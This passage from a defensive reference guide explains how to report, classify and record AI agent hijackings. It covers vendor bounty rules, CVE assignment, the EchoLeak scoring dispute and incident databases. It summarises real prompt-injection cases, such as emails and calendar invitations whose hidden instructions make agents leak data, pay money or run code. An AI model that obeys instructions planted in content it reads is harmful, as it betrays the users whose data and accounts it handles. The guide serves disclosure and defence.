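Once responders suspect a hijacking, they should tell the companies behind the products the agent was using. A vendor can search logs that its customers never see, and may be the only party able to fix the flaw. If the vendor agrees that a flaw exists, it may publish an advisory describing the flaw and its fix, and assign or request a CVE, a number others can use to refer to the flaw. This system developed around ordinary software, where a flaw belongs to particular versions and a patch removes it, but weaknesses that let planted text redirect an agent often don't fit that pattern.

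### Whom to tell

Suppose the caterer's customer has found instructions in the caterer's email and believes they made the agent pay the deposit. The fault may be in the model, which followed the instructions, or in the agent framework, which ran the payment without requiring anyone's approval. It may also be in the connector, the software that links the agent to the mailbox, or in the customer's own settings. An outsider often can't tell which, and more than one may need fixing.

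The maker of the product the customer was using is usually the best first contact, because it knows how the parts fit together and can bring in its suppliers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, provide for such forwarding. A CNA is an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers. If it receives a private report that only another CNA covers, it should notify that CNA or send the reporter there. If a vendor that is a CNA learns that the flaw is in a supplier's component, it must notify the supplier. If the supplier is also a CNA, the vendor must let it decide first whether to assign a CVE.

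| Where the fault may lie | A sign of it | Tell first | Tell as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The same text misleads the same model in other products | The product's maker | The model provider |
| Framework | A tool call ran without an approval that the settings required | The framework's maker | The deployer |
| Connector | The connector fetched or sent more than its permissions allowed | The connector's maker | The framework's maker |
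| Configuration | Somebody had turned off an approval or widened the agent's access | The deployer | The product's maker, if the setting was a default |

Under the CVE rules, a CNA should normally count an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, especially if it is surprising or poorly documented. It should not count a well-documented change that an authorised user made. If the customer's agent could make payments without approval by default, the vendor may have a flaw to fix, but if an administrator turned off the approval requirement, the vendor can reasonably answer that the product worked as configured.

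The reporter should first contact the vendor privately, because a public report lets anyone reuse the planted text. Private reports can go unanswered, as Khan's did at Cline, so the reporter should ask for a reply from a person.

### What to send

A vendor needs enough detail to find the run in its logs and, if possible, to repeat it. For a hijacking, that means the product and version, the model, the time and time zone, any session or request identifiers, and the settings for tools and approvals. The reporter should also send the planted content as an original file, since copying it from the screen can lose hidden text. The vendor also needs the tool calls that followed and a plain account of what the user asked for.

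The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets a higher standard for leading AI labs that want to assign CVEs to flaws they discover. They must provide reproducible evidence, validated by a person, identify the product by its repository or download, and give the most usable information they can about affected versions. The pilot also recommends recording the configuration and other conditions that an attack depends on. Labs should not assign a CVE if the attack works only in an unsupported installation or one with no real-world security relevance. Other researchers would benefit from following the same list, since a vendor can easily dismiss a demonstration that works only with the safeguards off.

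Victims are in a harder position than researchers because they usually have a single run, on a real account, and no safe way to repeat it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI's terms require issues to be consistently reproducible and any victim accounts in a test to belong to the researcher. A company that has just lost money should therefore report a security incident right away instead of waiting until it can meet the conditions for a reward. If it runs tests on spare accounts, it should report the failed attempts too, because "six of 20 attempts" helps a vendor far more than "it works".

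### What the vendors accept

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all accept reports of injections that cause harm, but they have different criteria for what qualifies. Microsoft (2025) calls indirect prompt injection one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it. It counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. It reasons that all text in a model's input is there to influence the output, so influence alone does not show a vulnerability.

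Severity depends on how much the victim has to do. In its classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates an injection as critical if it can steal another user's data or take privileged actions without a click from that user, and as important if the user has to click at least once. If the attacker can only change what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately.

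OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that may not qualify as conventional security flaws. The programme covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive data or do something harmful, if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. OpenAI's terms also require clear steps that would address the problem, and don't reward what it calls general product improvements.

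Google's criteria for AI bugs (Google, 2023) excluded issues that the company already knew about. In October 2025, Google launched a separate AI reward programme that pays up to $30,000. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two of Google's examples of qualifying attacks. In one, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, an injection sends a summary of somebody's email to the attacker.

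Anthropic publishes security advisories in the public repository of its coding agent, Claude Code. These cover only flaws the company has acknowledged, so they don't show how it handles reports it rejects.

Suppose a researcher finds an email that makes an assistant send private messages to a stranger in three out of ten attempts, without the user clicking anything. The impact is critical under Microsoft's table, although Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Google's published example describes almost the same attack, so this one should qualify unless Google already knows about it. It would miss the threshold for OpenAI's safety programme.

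OpenAI's threshold is a reasonable way to sort reports, since engineers can't easily fix something they can't reproduce. But it is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker who sends an email with a 10% success rate to 1,000 people with vulnerable assistants can expect about 100 hijackings.

### What a vendor may answer

A vendor decides separately whether to fix a flaw, pay for the report, publish an advisory and assign a CVE. Google's responses to reports about its coding tool, Antigravity, have varied. The programmer Simon Willison describes one report that Google classed as intended behaviour. Google's page for bug hunters listed data theft and code execution through injections into Antigravity's browser agent as known issues. Reports of these issues could not earn a reward, though Google was working on fixes.

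Yet Google paid for another report about injection in Antigravity. CyberScoop reports that the security company Pillar Security told Google about the flaw on 6 January 2026 and that Google patched it on 28 February. The attack bypassed Secure Mode, a setting meant to prevent this sort of code execution. Google may have responded differently because Pillar could point to a specific protection that had failed. Researchers who can do the same probably have a better chance of getting a fix than those who show only that the model can be tricked.

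A vendor that calls a report "out of scope" may mean only that it won't pay a reward, so the reporter should ask whether it also denies that there is a flaw and whether it plans a fix. The CVE rules require a CNA to offer a way to request a CVE without terms that restrict assigning or publishing it. If the only route is a bounty programme that forbids publication, the CNA loses its right to decide first whether to assign one. A company that has suffered an incident must still meet its statutory deadlines while it waits for an answer.

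A vendor may also fix a flaw without announcing it. ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. Hidden instructions in an email could make the tool find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), OpenAI received the report in June 2025, fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged the fix in September. That chronology doesn't include the reasons for the gap or whether OpenAI notified customers or considered a CVE.

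A vendor in this position can argue that customers have nothing to install, because the fix reaches everyone at once, and that publishing details may help attackers find variants. But customers may still need to check whether they lost anything before the fix. With ShadowLeak, they would have struggled to do this on their own, because the data left from OpenAI's servers and a company's own browser and network monitoring might have recorded nothing. The flaw had no known victims, but customers who never heard of it had no reason to check.

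### How a flaw gets a CVE

Each CNA has a published scope, which for a software company is usually its own products, so a vendor often decides whether a flaw in its own product receives a CVE. To limit this conflict of interest, the CVE Program gives the vendor the first chance to assign a CVE but not a veto. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation, called a Root, must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root has up to 72 hours from learning of the refusal to have another CNA assign a number.

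The rules give reporters less protection while the flaw is still private. A reporter who is told there is no vulnerability can open a dispute. If the vendor accepts that the flaw exists but won't assign a CVE, another CNA with the right scope may assign one or ask a CNA of last resort to do so. If the vendor doesn't answer, the rules require a response "in a timely manner" but don't set a number of days. The 72-hour deadline applies only after the flaw is published, when attackers can read about it too.

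The current rules allow CVEs for hosted services and AI products. For a time, only the provider of a cloud service could assign or request one. Now a CNA must not decide whether to assign a CVE solely on the type of technology, and the rules list cloud services and artificial intelligence as examples. If every product in the record exists only as a fully hosted service, the CNA must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" so that administrators know they have no copy of their own to update.

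Not every fixed flaw gets a CVE number. A CNA should assign one if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability and somebody has published the flaw or is expected to. The CNA should also publish the flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. A vendor that decides neither of these last two conditions applies can fix the flaw without publishing it. The rules then forbid the vendor to assign a CVE unless the flaw is going to become public some other way, so quietly fixed flaws tend not to get one.

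Malicious releases may also go without a CVE. Under the rules, a product altered to become malicious may count as a vulnerability, and the CNA decides whether it does. Cline's unauthorised version 2.3.0 has no CVE, which is consistent with the rules but makes the release harder to find.

### EchoLeak from report to record

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through the whole process. An attacker could send an email that Copilot would later retrieve while answering a user's question. Instructions in the email made Copilot gather other information it could access and include it in a request the attacker could observe. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

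The security company Aim contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The full record, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April. Microsoft published the record on 11 June, just over an hour after Fortune (2025) reported the flaw as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and, Windows Central reports, stated that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data.

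The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment dated three days after publication. This means CISA knew of no exploitation at that point, but the assessment can't rule out an unnoticed theft between January and May, or earlier.

#### The weakness class

CVE records classify flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of software weakness. Microsoft first classified EchoLeak as CWE-77, command injection. A copy of the public entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), shows the change to CWE-74 on 20 February 2026. CWE-74 is a broader class that covers injection of any kind, in which a program passes on special elements that a later component misinterprets. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, still lists CWE-77 in its *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), so two investigators using different databases could file the same flaw under different types.

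CWE-1427 is a closer match because it covers the failure to neutralise input that a program uses in a prompt to a language model. The older classes are meant for input containing special characters or commands that a program can remove or disarm, and a planted instruction may contain none. They still suit flaws where the model's output goes straight into a command line or a web page, because the programmer can repair how the program handles that output. For EchoLeak, an investigator learns little more from CWE-74 than that one component misread what another had passed to it.

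#### Why the scores differ

CVSS, the common formula for severity, produces a score from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it a 7.5 (high). Each score comes from a vector, a short code that lists the scorer's answers to eight questions about the flaw.

The two scorers gave the same answer to six of the eight questions. Both said that an attack on Copilot could be made over a network, had low complexity, and required no account and no action by the user. These four answers produce an exploitability score of 3.9 in both cases. Both also said that the loss of confidentiality was high and that the flaw did not affect availability. They disagreed about integrity (whether an attacker could alter data) and scope (whether the damage extended beyond the part of the system responsible for the flaw).

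| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability | None (0) | None (0) |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Combined impact | 1 − (0.44 × 0.78) = 0.657 | 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 |
| Impact score | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Exploitability score | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Sum before rounding | 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29 | 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.48 |
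| Base score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The formula combines the three kinds of damage by multiplying together the fraction left undamaged in each, then subtracting the result from 1. If the scope is unchanged, it multiplies this combined impact by 6.42. If the scope has changed, it uses a steeper calculation, which gives Microsoft's 4.7, and later raises the total by 8%. In both cases, it then rounds the score up to the next tenth.

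Scope accounts for more of the gap than integrity does. Changing only the scope in NVD's vector would raise its score from 7.5 to 8.6, while changing only the integrity impact would raise it to 8.2. Neither scorer explains its choices in the record. Microsoft may have reasoned that a flaw in Copilot exposed mail and files that other services protect, while NVD may have reasoned that Copilot already had permission to read them. Both readings are defensible, because CVSS wasn't designed for a program that reads everything on a user's behalf. Microsoft's choice of a low integrity impact is harder to explain, since the description of the flaw mentions only disclosure.

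Microsoft's vector also lists working exploit code as unproven and an official fix as available, which would lower Microsoft's score to 8.1. A company that treats only critical flaws as urgent would therefore treat this flaw as urgent under only one of the three scores.

#### What the record leaves out

The CVE record for EchoLeak gives investigators little help in determining whether the flaw affected a particular company. The version field contains only a dash, and no entry gives the date when the flaw appeared or when Microsoft fixed it. The rules allow a CNA to identify an affected product by dates, which would have been the obvious choice for a service that doesn't show customers version numbers. The months when the flaw was reported and patched come from press coverage.

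The record also omits what kind of content carried the instructions and what traces an attack would leave in a customer's logs. Its one-sentence description uses the phrase "Ai command injection" but doesn't include the words "email", "agent" or "prompt injection", so a search for those terms would miss it. An investigator would have to start with Microsoft's advisory and Aim's report, which the record links to.

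Automated data can also cause confusion. On 16 November 2026, the GCVE page showed about a 7% chance that somebody would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, a higher forecast than for 94% of catalogued flaws. But Microsoft had repaired its servers 18 months earlier, so no customer could still be running the vulnerable service.

### What the advisories add up to

The product's name makes EchoLeak's record easy to recognise as an AI flaw, but many other records are harder to identify. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories mentioning terms related to language models that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. The advisories have fields for the affected package, its versions, the severity and the CWE class, but none for whether a model was involved, so the researchers had to read the documentation of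 all 133 affected packages to find out. The main purpose of 33 packages, which accounted for 35 advisories, had nothing to do with language models.

The weakness classes were mostly old. Code injection was the most common, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. CWE-1427 was not among the ten most common classes. Shifat and colleagues conclude that language models have not brought new types of coding error. Their evidence supports this for the errors people report and label, but if advisory writers habitually choose the older classes, a new type of weakness would not show up in the labels.

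To look beyond the labels, two of the researchers read 100 advisories chosen at random from the 260 for packages with a definite or possible connection to language models. They assigned each advisory to one or more of ten risk categories from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Their initial assignments agreed closely, and they then settled their differences. They put 44 advisories under supply chain risks, 20 under excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) and 18 under prompt injection.

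Ten of the 18 prompt injection advisories also involved excessive agency, ten involved unsafe handling of the model's output, and seven fell into all three categories. This supports the idea that an injection often does damage because a product lets the model's output reach something powerful. Five of the 18 had the CWE label for command injection. An investigator searching by that label would find them mixed in with ordinary command injection flaws, with nothing in the structured fields to tell them apart.

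The 18 are not a count of agent hijackings, because advisories describe flaws rather than incidents, and OWASP's category also covers instructions that users type in themselves. The sample also leaves out vendors' own advisories and CVEs that never appeared on GitHub, and flaws in closed products such as Copilot are more likely to be found in those.

Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports the five highest advisory counts from OWASP's June 2026 review of 53 agent projects. The workflow platform n8n had 57 advisories, Claude Code 22, AutoGPT 15, Dify 13 and Roo-Code 11.

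These totals don't show which agents are least secure. A project that invites reports and publishes every fix will have more advisories than one that repairs flaws quietly, and popular projects attract more researchers. The totals also include flaws of every kind, so despite the article's headline, they don't show how many involved prompt injection. Shifat and colleagues classed n8n as software that works well without a language model, so some of its 57 advisories may have nothing to do with AI.

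### A CVE for a weakness that no patch removes

Vendors can patch the route an attack takes, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, but not the model's tendency to follow planted instructions. Security specialists could reasonably disagree about whether that weakness should have a CVE.

One argument against assigning a CVE is that companies use CVEs to track fixes. They scan their systems for CVE numbers, install the fixed version and close the ticket. If there is no fixed version, the ticket stays open and staff learn to ignore it. Assigning a new number to each rewording of an instruction would also flood the catalogue with entries that add no new information. Under the CVE rules, getting past an inherently imperfect detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability. Microsoft describes indirect prompt injection as an inherent risk of current language models, so it designs its products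 assuming that some injections will succeed.

The CVE rules state that a CNA should assign a CVE to a vulnerability whether or not a fix is available. This already happens with ordinary software. About a fifth of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected had no fix when they gathered the data. Customers can act without a patch, for instance by disconnecting the mailbox or requiring approval for payments, but only if they know about the problem. A shared CVE number also lets investigators connect a strange payment at one company with a researcher's demonstration at another. If a CNA can't decide after a good-faith effort, then under the rules, it should assign one.

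Much of the disagreement disappears if the CVE describes what a product allows planted text to do. The CVE rules cover flaws that arise because one product uses another's functions. If those functions can be used securely, each product that uses them insecurely must get its own CVE. Otherwise, all the products must share one. A single CVE for "language models follow planted instructions" would be accurate but useless to anyone investigating a particular payment. Products can limit the damage even when the model follows planted instructions. Microsoft, for example, blocks known ways of sending data out, whatever Copilot writes. A product without such a block has a specific flaw that its maker can fix and others can look up.

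This approach works less well when the product is meant to do what makes the attack possible. An assistant that reads email and pays invoices needs both abilities, so its maker can't remove either one. Requiring approval for each payment would help, but a vendor may say that customers bought the assistant to avoid that. If the assistant pays without approval by default, a CVE still seems better than none, because the customer can change the setting. But if the customer knowingly chose to allow this, the rules weigh against a CVE, and the hijacking may never appear in the CVE catalogue.

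## Recording the case in public incident databases

A CVE record has no place for the company that lost money. A victim can still report the hijacking to an incident database.

The AI Incident Database collects published reports of AI harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news stories. MITRE, the US non-profit that operates the CVE list, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It also runs a confidential scheme for sharing incidents. OWASP's agent security group keeps a list of AI breaches. In 2026, OWASP compared its expert ranking of AI risks with thousands of records from existing databases. Another public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, sorts more than 7,000 entries by OWASP's risk categories.

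### What each database accepts

| Database | Who may submit | Who checks | What counts as an entry | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a public source | Human editors | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, with potential harms listed separately as "issues" | Date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems involved |
| OECD monitor | Nobody, because software selects news stories | Language models | A reported event that caused harm ("incident") or plausibly could ("hazard") | Summary, harm type, severity, country, industry, people affected |
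| ATLAS case studies | Anyone | MITRE | A real attack or a realistic test | Attack techniques, with possible defences |
| MITRE's incident sharing | Anyone | MITRE, which removes identifying details | An attack or accident involving an AI system in use | Affected system and users, attacker, how somebody detected it |
| OWASP's 2026 collection | Nobody directly | Software classifiers | A record from a vulnerability database or an AI-harm database | Risk category |
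| GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents | No stated rule | No stated rule | A publicly disclosed security incident | Date, title, severity, risk categories, CVE |

If the caterer's customer wants a public record of the payment in the AI Incident Database, someone, such as the company or a journalist, must first write about the case, because the database works from published sources. Anyone can then submit the account, and people review it, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the database's founder.

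The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), last revised on 1 October, requires an incident to have a specific event, a harm or near harm, and an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way. A vulnerability report without any harm from exploitation is generally classed as an issue, not an incident, so the database separates flaws from incidents fairly well.

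Failed attacks are harder to classify. One can count as a near harm if it put a real target in danger and something independent of the system prevented the damage. It usually doesn't count if a built-in safeguard stopped it as designed. For example, a case could qualify if a bank clerk stops the customer's payment, but probably won't if the agent framework's own approval step does. The database will therefore tend to leave out hijackings that well-designed products stop.

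Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD monitor has a field for the planted text, the tool call that brought it in, or the strength of the evidence that it caused the harm. In the AI Incident Database, these details have to fit into a description of about 500 characters or stay in the attached reports. Editors may apply the tag "AI agent systems" only if the evidence shows that the system took consequential steps through tools or permissions. The tag covers agents that made mistakes as well as agents that attackers hijacked, so an investigator looking for hijackings still has to read the descriptions. The editors keep the full text of each source, so it remains available if the original page disappears.

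A company that wants to avoid publicity can report to AI Incident Sharing, which MITRE launched in October 2024 (MITRE, 2024). MITRE shares anonymised data with a group of trusted contributors and considers each submitter's organisation for membership of that group. The form has few required fields, to encourage people to report (IT Brew, *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative*, 2024). The scheme builds on STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging security data, so members can combine its reports with their other security records (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, 2024).

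Anonymity matters because admitting an incident can be expensive. McGregor argues that product liability makes it politically difficult to collect data on AI accidents, although companies find it commercially simpler to cooperate on security. The drawback is that outsiders can't see how many hijacking reports MITRE has received, or check any of them.

### How a demonstration became an incident

In March 2026 the OECD monitor listed a flaw in Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. According to the OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft*, researchers at the security company Zenity found that malicious calendar invitations could hijack the agent. An attacker could then take local files and steal credentials from the password manager 1Password. The entry is labeled an "incident", although it doesn't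 identify any attacker who did this or anyone who lost data.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Zenity's demonstration fits the definition of a hazard, unless somebody other than the researchers was affected.

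As of September 2025, software chose each event's label. A commercial news service processed more than 150,000 articles a day and grouped those about the same event. One OpenAI model discarded events that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one used a summary of each remaining event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then classified the individual articles, and the most common article label replaced the event's label if the two differed. For example, if two of three articles about a demonstration read like accounts of a theft, the event could become an incident even if the third article described it more clearly.

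The Comet entry doesn't show how the models classified each article, but it includes an AI-generated explanation. The explanation first claims "direct harm" to privacy, then refers to the "potential theft" of sensitive data. It concludes that the case is an incident because the exploit "was demonstrated" and is therefore more than a theoretical risk. But the OECD's definition of a hazard also covers working attacks that have not yet hurt anyone.

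The summary is also AI-generated and, under the published method, based on up to three articles, chosen partly by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. It could therefore rely on a popular newspaper's article instead of a better technical account in a specialist publication. The OECD warns that it doesn't independently verify the articles' contents.

An investigator who suspects that Comet leaked a customer's files would need several facts that are missing from the entry:

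- the affected versions and operating systems
- the dates when Zenity reported the flaw and Perplexity fixed it
- any CVE or advisory
- the default settings that, according to the summary, left some of the weaknesses in place
- what the user had asked the agent to do when it read the invitation

The last of these would help establish who was at risk. The summary describes the attack as needing no user interaction, which could mean either that the agent read invitations by itself or only that the user didn't have to click anything after giving it an ordinary task. The classification fields list the system's task as "content generation" and its business function as "other", so someone filtering for browser agents would have little to identify the entry by.

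The entry is still useful as a pointer to the news coverage, and from there to Zenity's research. The OECD could improve later entries by collecting information on more of the 29 criteria in its own *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. But more fields won't solve the problem if the software fills them in from the same three articles. The OECD also plans to accept outside submissions, which would let a researcher or vendor supply the missing facts.

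### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

MITRE also used the word "incident" for researchers' findings when it examined OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced the results on 9 February, eight days before that release. The report itself, by MITRE (2026), describes four cases:

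| Date | What happened | Did third-party content hijack the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and reached stored credentials | No, the researcher gave the agent commands directly |
| 26 January | Researchers published an add-on with hidden instructions as a proof of concept | Yes, in a demonstration |
| 1 February | A researcher showed that a click on a malicious link could take over the user's machine | No, the link changed the agent's settings through a software flaw |
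| 3 February | The security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make the agent run code and obey later commands | Yes, in a demonstration |

All four are flaws as this reference uses the term, but only two involve indirect prompt injection. MITRE names no criminal attacker and no victim. The add-on had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the researchers had exploited weaknesses in the download site to make it look trustworthy, so that count is poor evidence of how many people installed it.

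MITRE broke each case down into techniques, such as changing an agent's settings or sending data out through one of its tools, and drew a graph of how they connect. This is more useful than a news summary. An investigator who finds altered settings on a hijacked machine can look up which techniques came before and after that step in the published cases, then search the logs for them. Sundar describes the most common techniques as choke points that adversaries rely on. Four cases, all from researchers, can't establish that, because researchers choose attacks that are new or striking and criminals may prefer others.

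Since September 2025, ATLAS has separated demonstrations from real attacks by giving each technique a maturity label, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" technique has worked in a test on a realistic system, and a "realized" technique has been used by an attacker in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by these labels and that MITRE updates it monthly.

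The labels in MITRE's OpenClaw report describe techniques, so they are easy to misread as claims about OpenClaw itself. The report lists data theft through an agent's tools as "realized," which by MITRE's definition means that an attacker has used the technique against some AI system, not necessarily that anyone has stolen data from an OpenClaw user this way. It lists data destruction through an agent's tools as "demonstrated," though an OpenClaw agent has deleted a user's emails by mistake, without any attacker.

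MITRE also suggests using a technique's maturity to estimate how likely an attack is in practice. This estimate is rough because a technique gets the highest label after one confirmed attack, however many follow. A technique that victims rarely detect could also stay at "demonstrated" long after criminals have adopted it.

### Why OWASP's votes and records disagree

OWASP publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied on the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. The 2026 edition also drew on what OWASP (2026) calls "thousands of real-world AI security incidents".

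According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the OWASP project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database, and its classifiers found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time it had enough data to influence the decision. Records in vulnerability databases normally describe flaws, so many of the 7,714 may not be incidents, despite OWASP's wording.

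Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection came first in the final ranking even though it accounted for few of the recorded incidents. Misinformation was among the top threats by number of incidents but ranked only seventh, up from ninth. Expert votes evidently still count heavily in the ranking.

The disagreement could mean that prompt injection rarely causes harm. This would fit the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, but both collections depend on public reports and may miss the same incidents.

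Poor detection would also lower the count, because victims can't report hijackings they never notice. Studying the existing records won't reveal these cases. Finding them would require searching complete agent logs from ordinary use for third-party instructions that an agent followed, including logs from companies that had noticed nothing wrong.

In other cases, the victim notices the harm but can't establish the cause. An incident may be recorded as an assistant disclosing private files, with no cause given, and a classifier would then have reason to label it a data leak. The 1,075 records that OWASP could not sort make up about 14% of the collection. Even if all of them were prompt injections, they might not fully explain the gap, but there could also be prompt injections among the sorted records, filed under other categories. Shifat and colleagues found that prompt injection often overlaps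 with other risk categories, so if a classifier had to choose a single category for each record, it could easily choose one of the others.

Duplicates could skew the count in either direction. The unauthorised Cline release, for example, has three public entries, and only incident 1680 mentions the suspected hijacking. If a collection included all three without matching them, one event would add two records about a compromised package and one about prompt injection. On the other hand, a well-publicised injection flaw such as EchoLeak might appear several times. Removing duplicates would help, but merging records can lose the cause if the least informative one is kept.

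The choice of sources probably explains much of the gap. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in software that customers install, so they under-represent injections that a vendor fixes quietly on its own servers. The AI Incident Database normally excludes demonstrations that cause no harm, which removes most public evidence of prompt injection. Misinformation is much easier to record than a hijacking, for which the evidence usually sits in private logs. When a lawyer files a document with invented citations, the court has a dated public copy and the opposing side has a strong incentive to point out the mistake.

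None of this shows that the experts are right. They may give prompt injection too much weight because researchers demonstrate it often, or they may be voting on how bad a future attack could be, which past incidents can't measure. Publicly documented harm from prompt injection is uncommon compared with other recorded AI problems, but the records don't show how often attackers succeed.

OWASP's work on agents also mixes demonstrations with attacks. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by a leader of its agent project, states on a slide about EchoLeak that Copilot leaked data using the victim's permissions, although that flaw had no known victims. Claw Times reports that OWASP's round-up of exploits for early 2026 covers eight incidents, including a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Claude as a tool. Claude was following the attackers' own instructions,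 so this was misuse and not a hijacking. Demonstrations and misuse both belong in a guide to AI security, but anyone counting hijackings has to exclude them.

### What the counts can support

| Count | Can support | Cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | A type of harm has reportedly happened, and the sources are available to check | How often it happens, or which company's products are safest |
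| Incidents and hazards in the OECD monitor | How much news coverage a type of AI problem receives | How many agents attackers have hijacked |
| ATLAS case studies and maturity labels | Which techniques work, and whether MITRE knows of real use | How often attackers use or succeed with them |
| MITRE's confidential reports | Comparisons by members who can see the data | Any total that the public can verify |
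| OWASP's 2026 collection | Which types of problem existing databases record most | The share of all AI harm that prompt injection causes |
| GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents | A list of cases to look up | A rate, or a count of hijackings, without checking each entry |

The unit of counting varies between databases. McGregor's title refers to 6,173 reports, but the AI Incident Database can attach many reports to one incident. The OECD's monitor also groups articles, but only for about four days. The OECD warns that software may mistake later coverage for a new event, so a case that returns to the news when a company publishes its investigation could appear twice. Its methodology page gives two averages for the monitor's output, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day.

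The OECD treats the data more carefully in its research than the labels on individual entries might suggest. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A rising share for cyberattacks would show that the press is paying more attention to them relative to other AI problems, which could be due to more attacks, a single dramatic demonstration or less news about the other problems.

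A count of hijackings would also need a measure of exposure. McGregor compares this to judging driverless cars by the mile, since total harm can grow while each journey gets safer. For agents, the equivalent might be the number of tasks in which an agent read third-party content while it had permission to take actions that could cause harm. Vendors could estimate this from their own records, but the public databases don't contain it. Without it, a doubling of reported hijackings could mean that agents had become easier to hijack or that twice as many people were using them.

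The quality of the caterer's record will depend mostly on what the customer publishes. A useful write-up would give separate evidence that the email contained instructions, that the agent followed them and that money left the account. It would also include the product's version, the dates and any CVE or advisory number, so that editors can match the case to existing entries. If the logs don't show why the agent paid, the customer should say so, because an editor or a language model may otherwise describe a suspected hijacking as confirmed.

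## Meeting legal duties to report incidents and keep logs

A company can choose whether to report a hijacking to a public database, but the law may require it to tell a regulator. Suppose a French furniture retailer uses an agent to handle supplier email. On Monday the agent opens a price list that contains hidden instructions and sends a stranger a file with the names, addresses and orders of 3,000 customers. An employee finds the outgoing message at 10:00 on Tuesday. The agent is a German vendor's program, installed on the retailer's own computers, and uses a model from a developer in California.

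Under the rules in force in December 2026, the retailer almost certainly has to report the leak, the vendor probably does too, and the model's developer probably doesn't.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Does this case qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The retailer, to the data protection authority | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Almost certainly |
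| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaw | The vendor, to a national incident response team (CSIRT) and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in the product | 24 hours, 72 hours, and 14 days after a fix is available | Yes, if the evidence shows an attack |
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | The vendor, to the same bodies | An incident that affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could let in malicious code | 24 hours, 72 hours, and one month after the 72-hour report | Probably |
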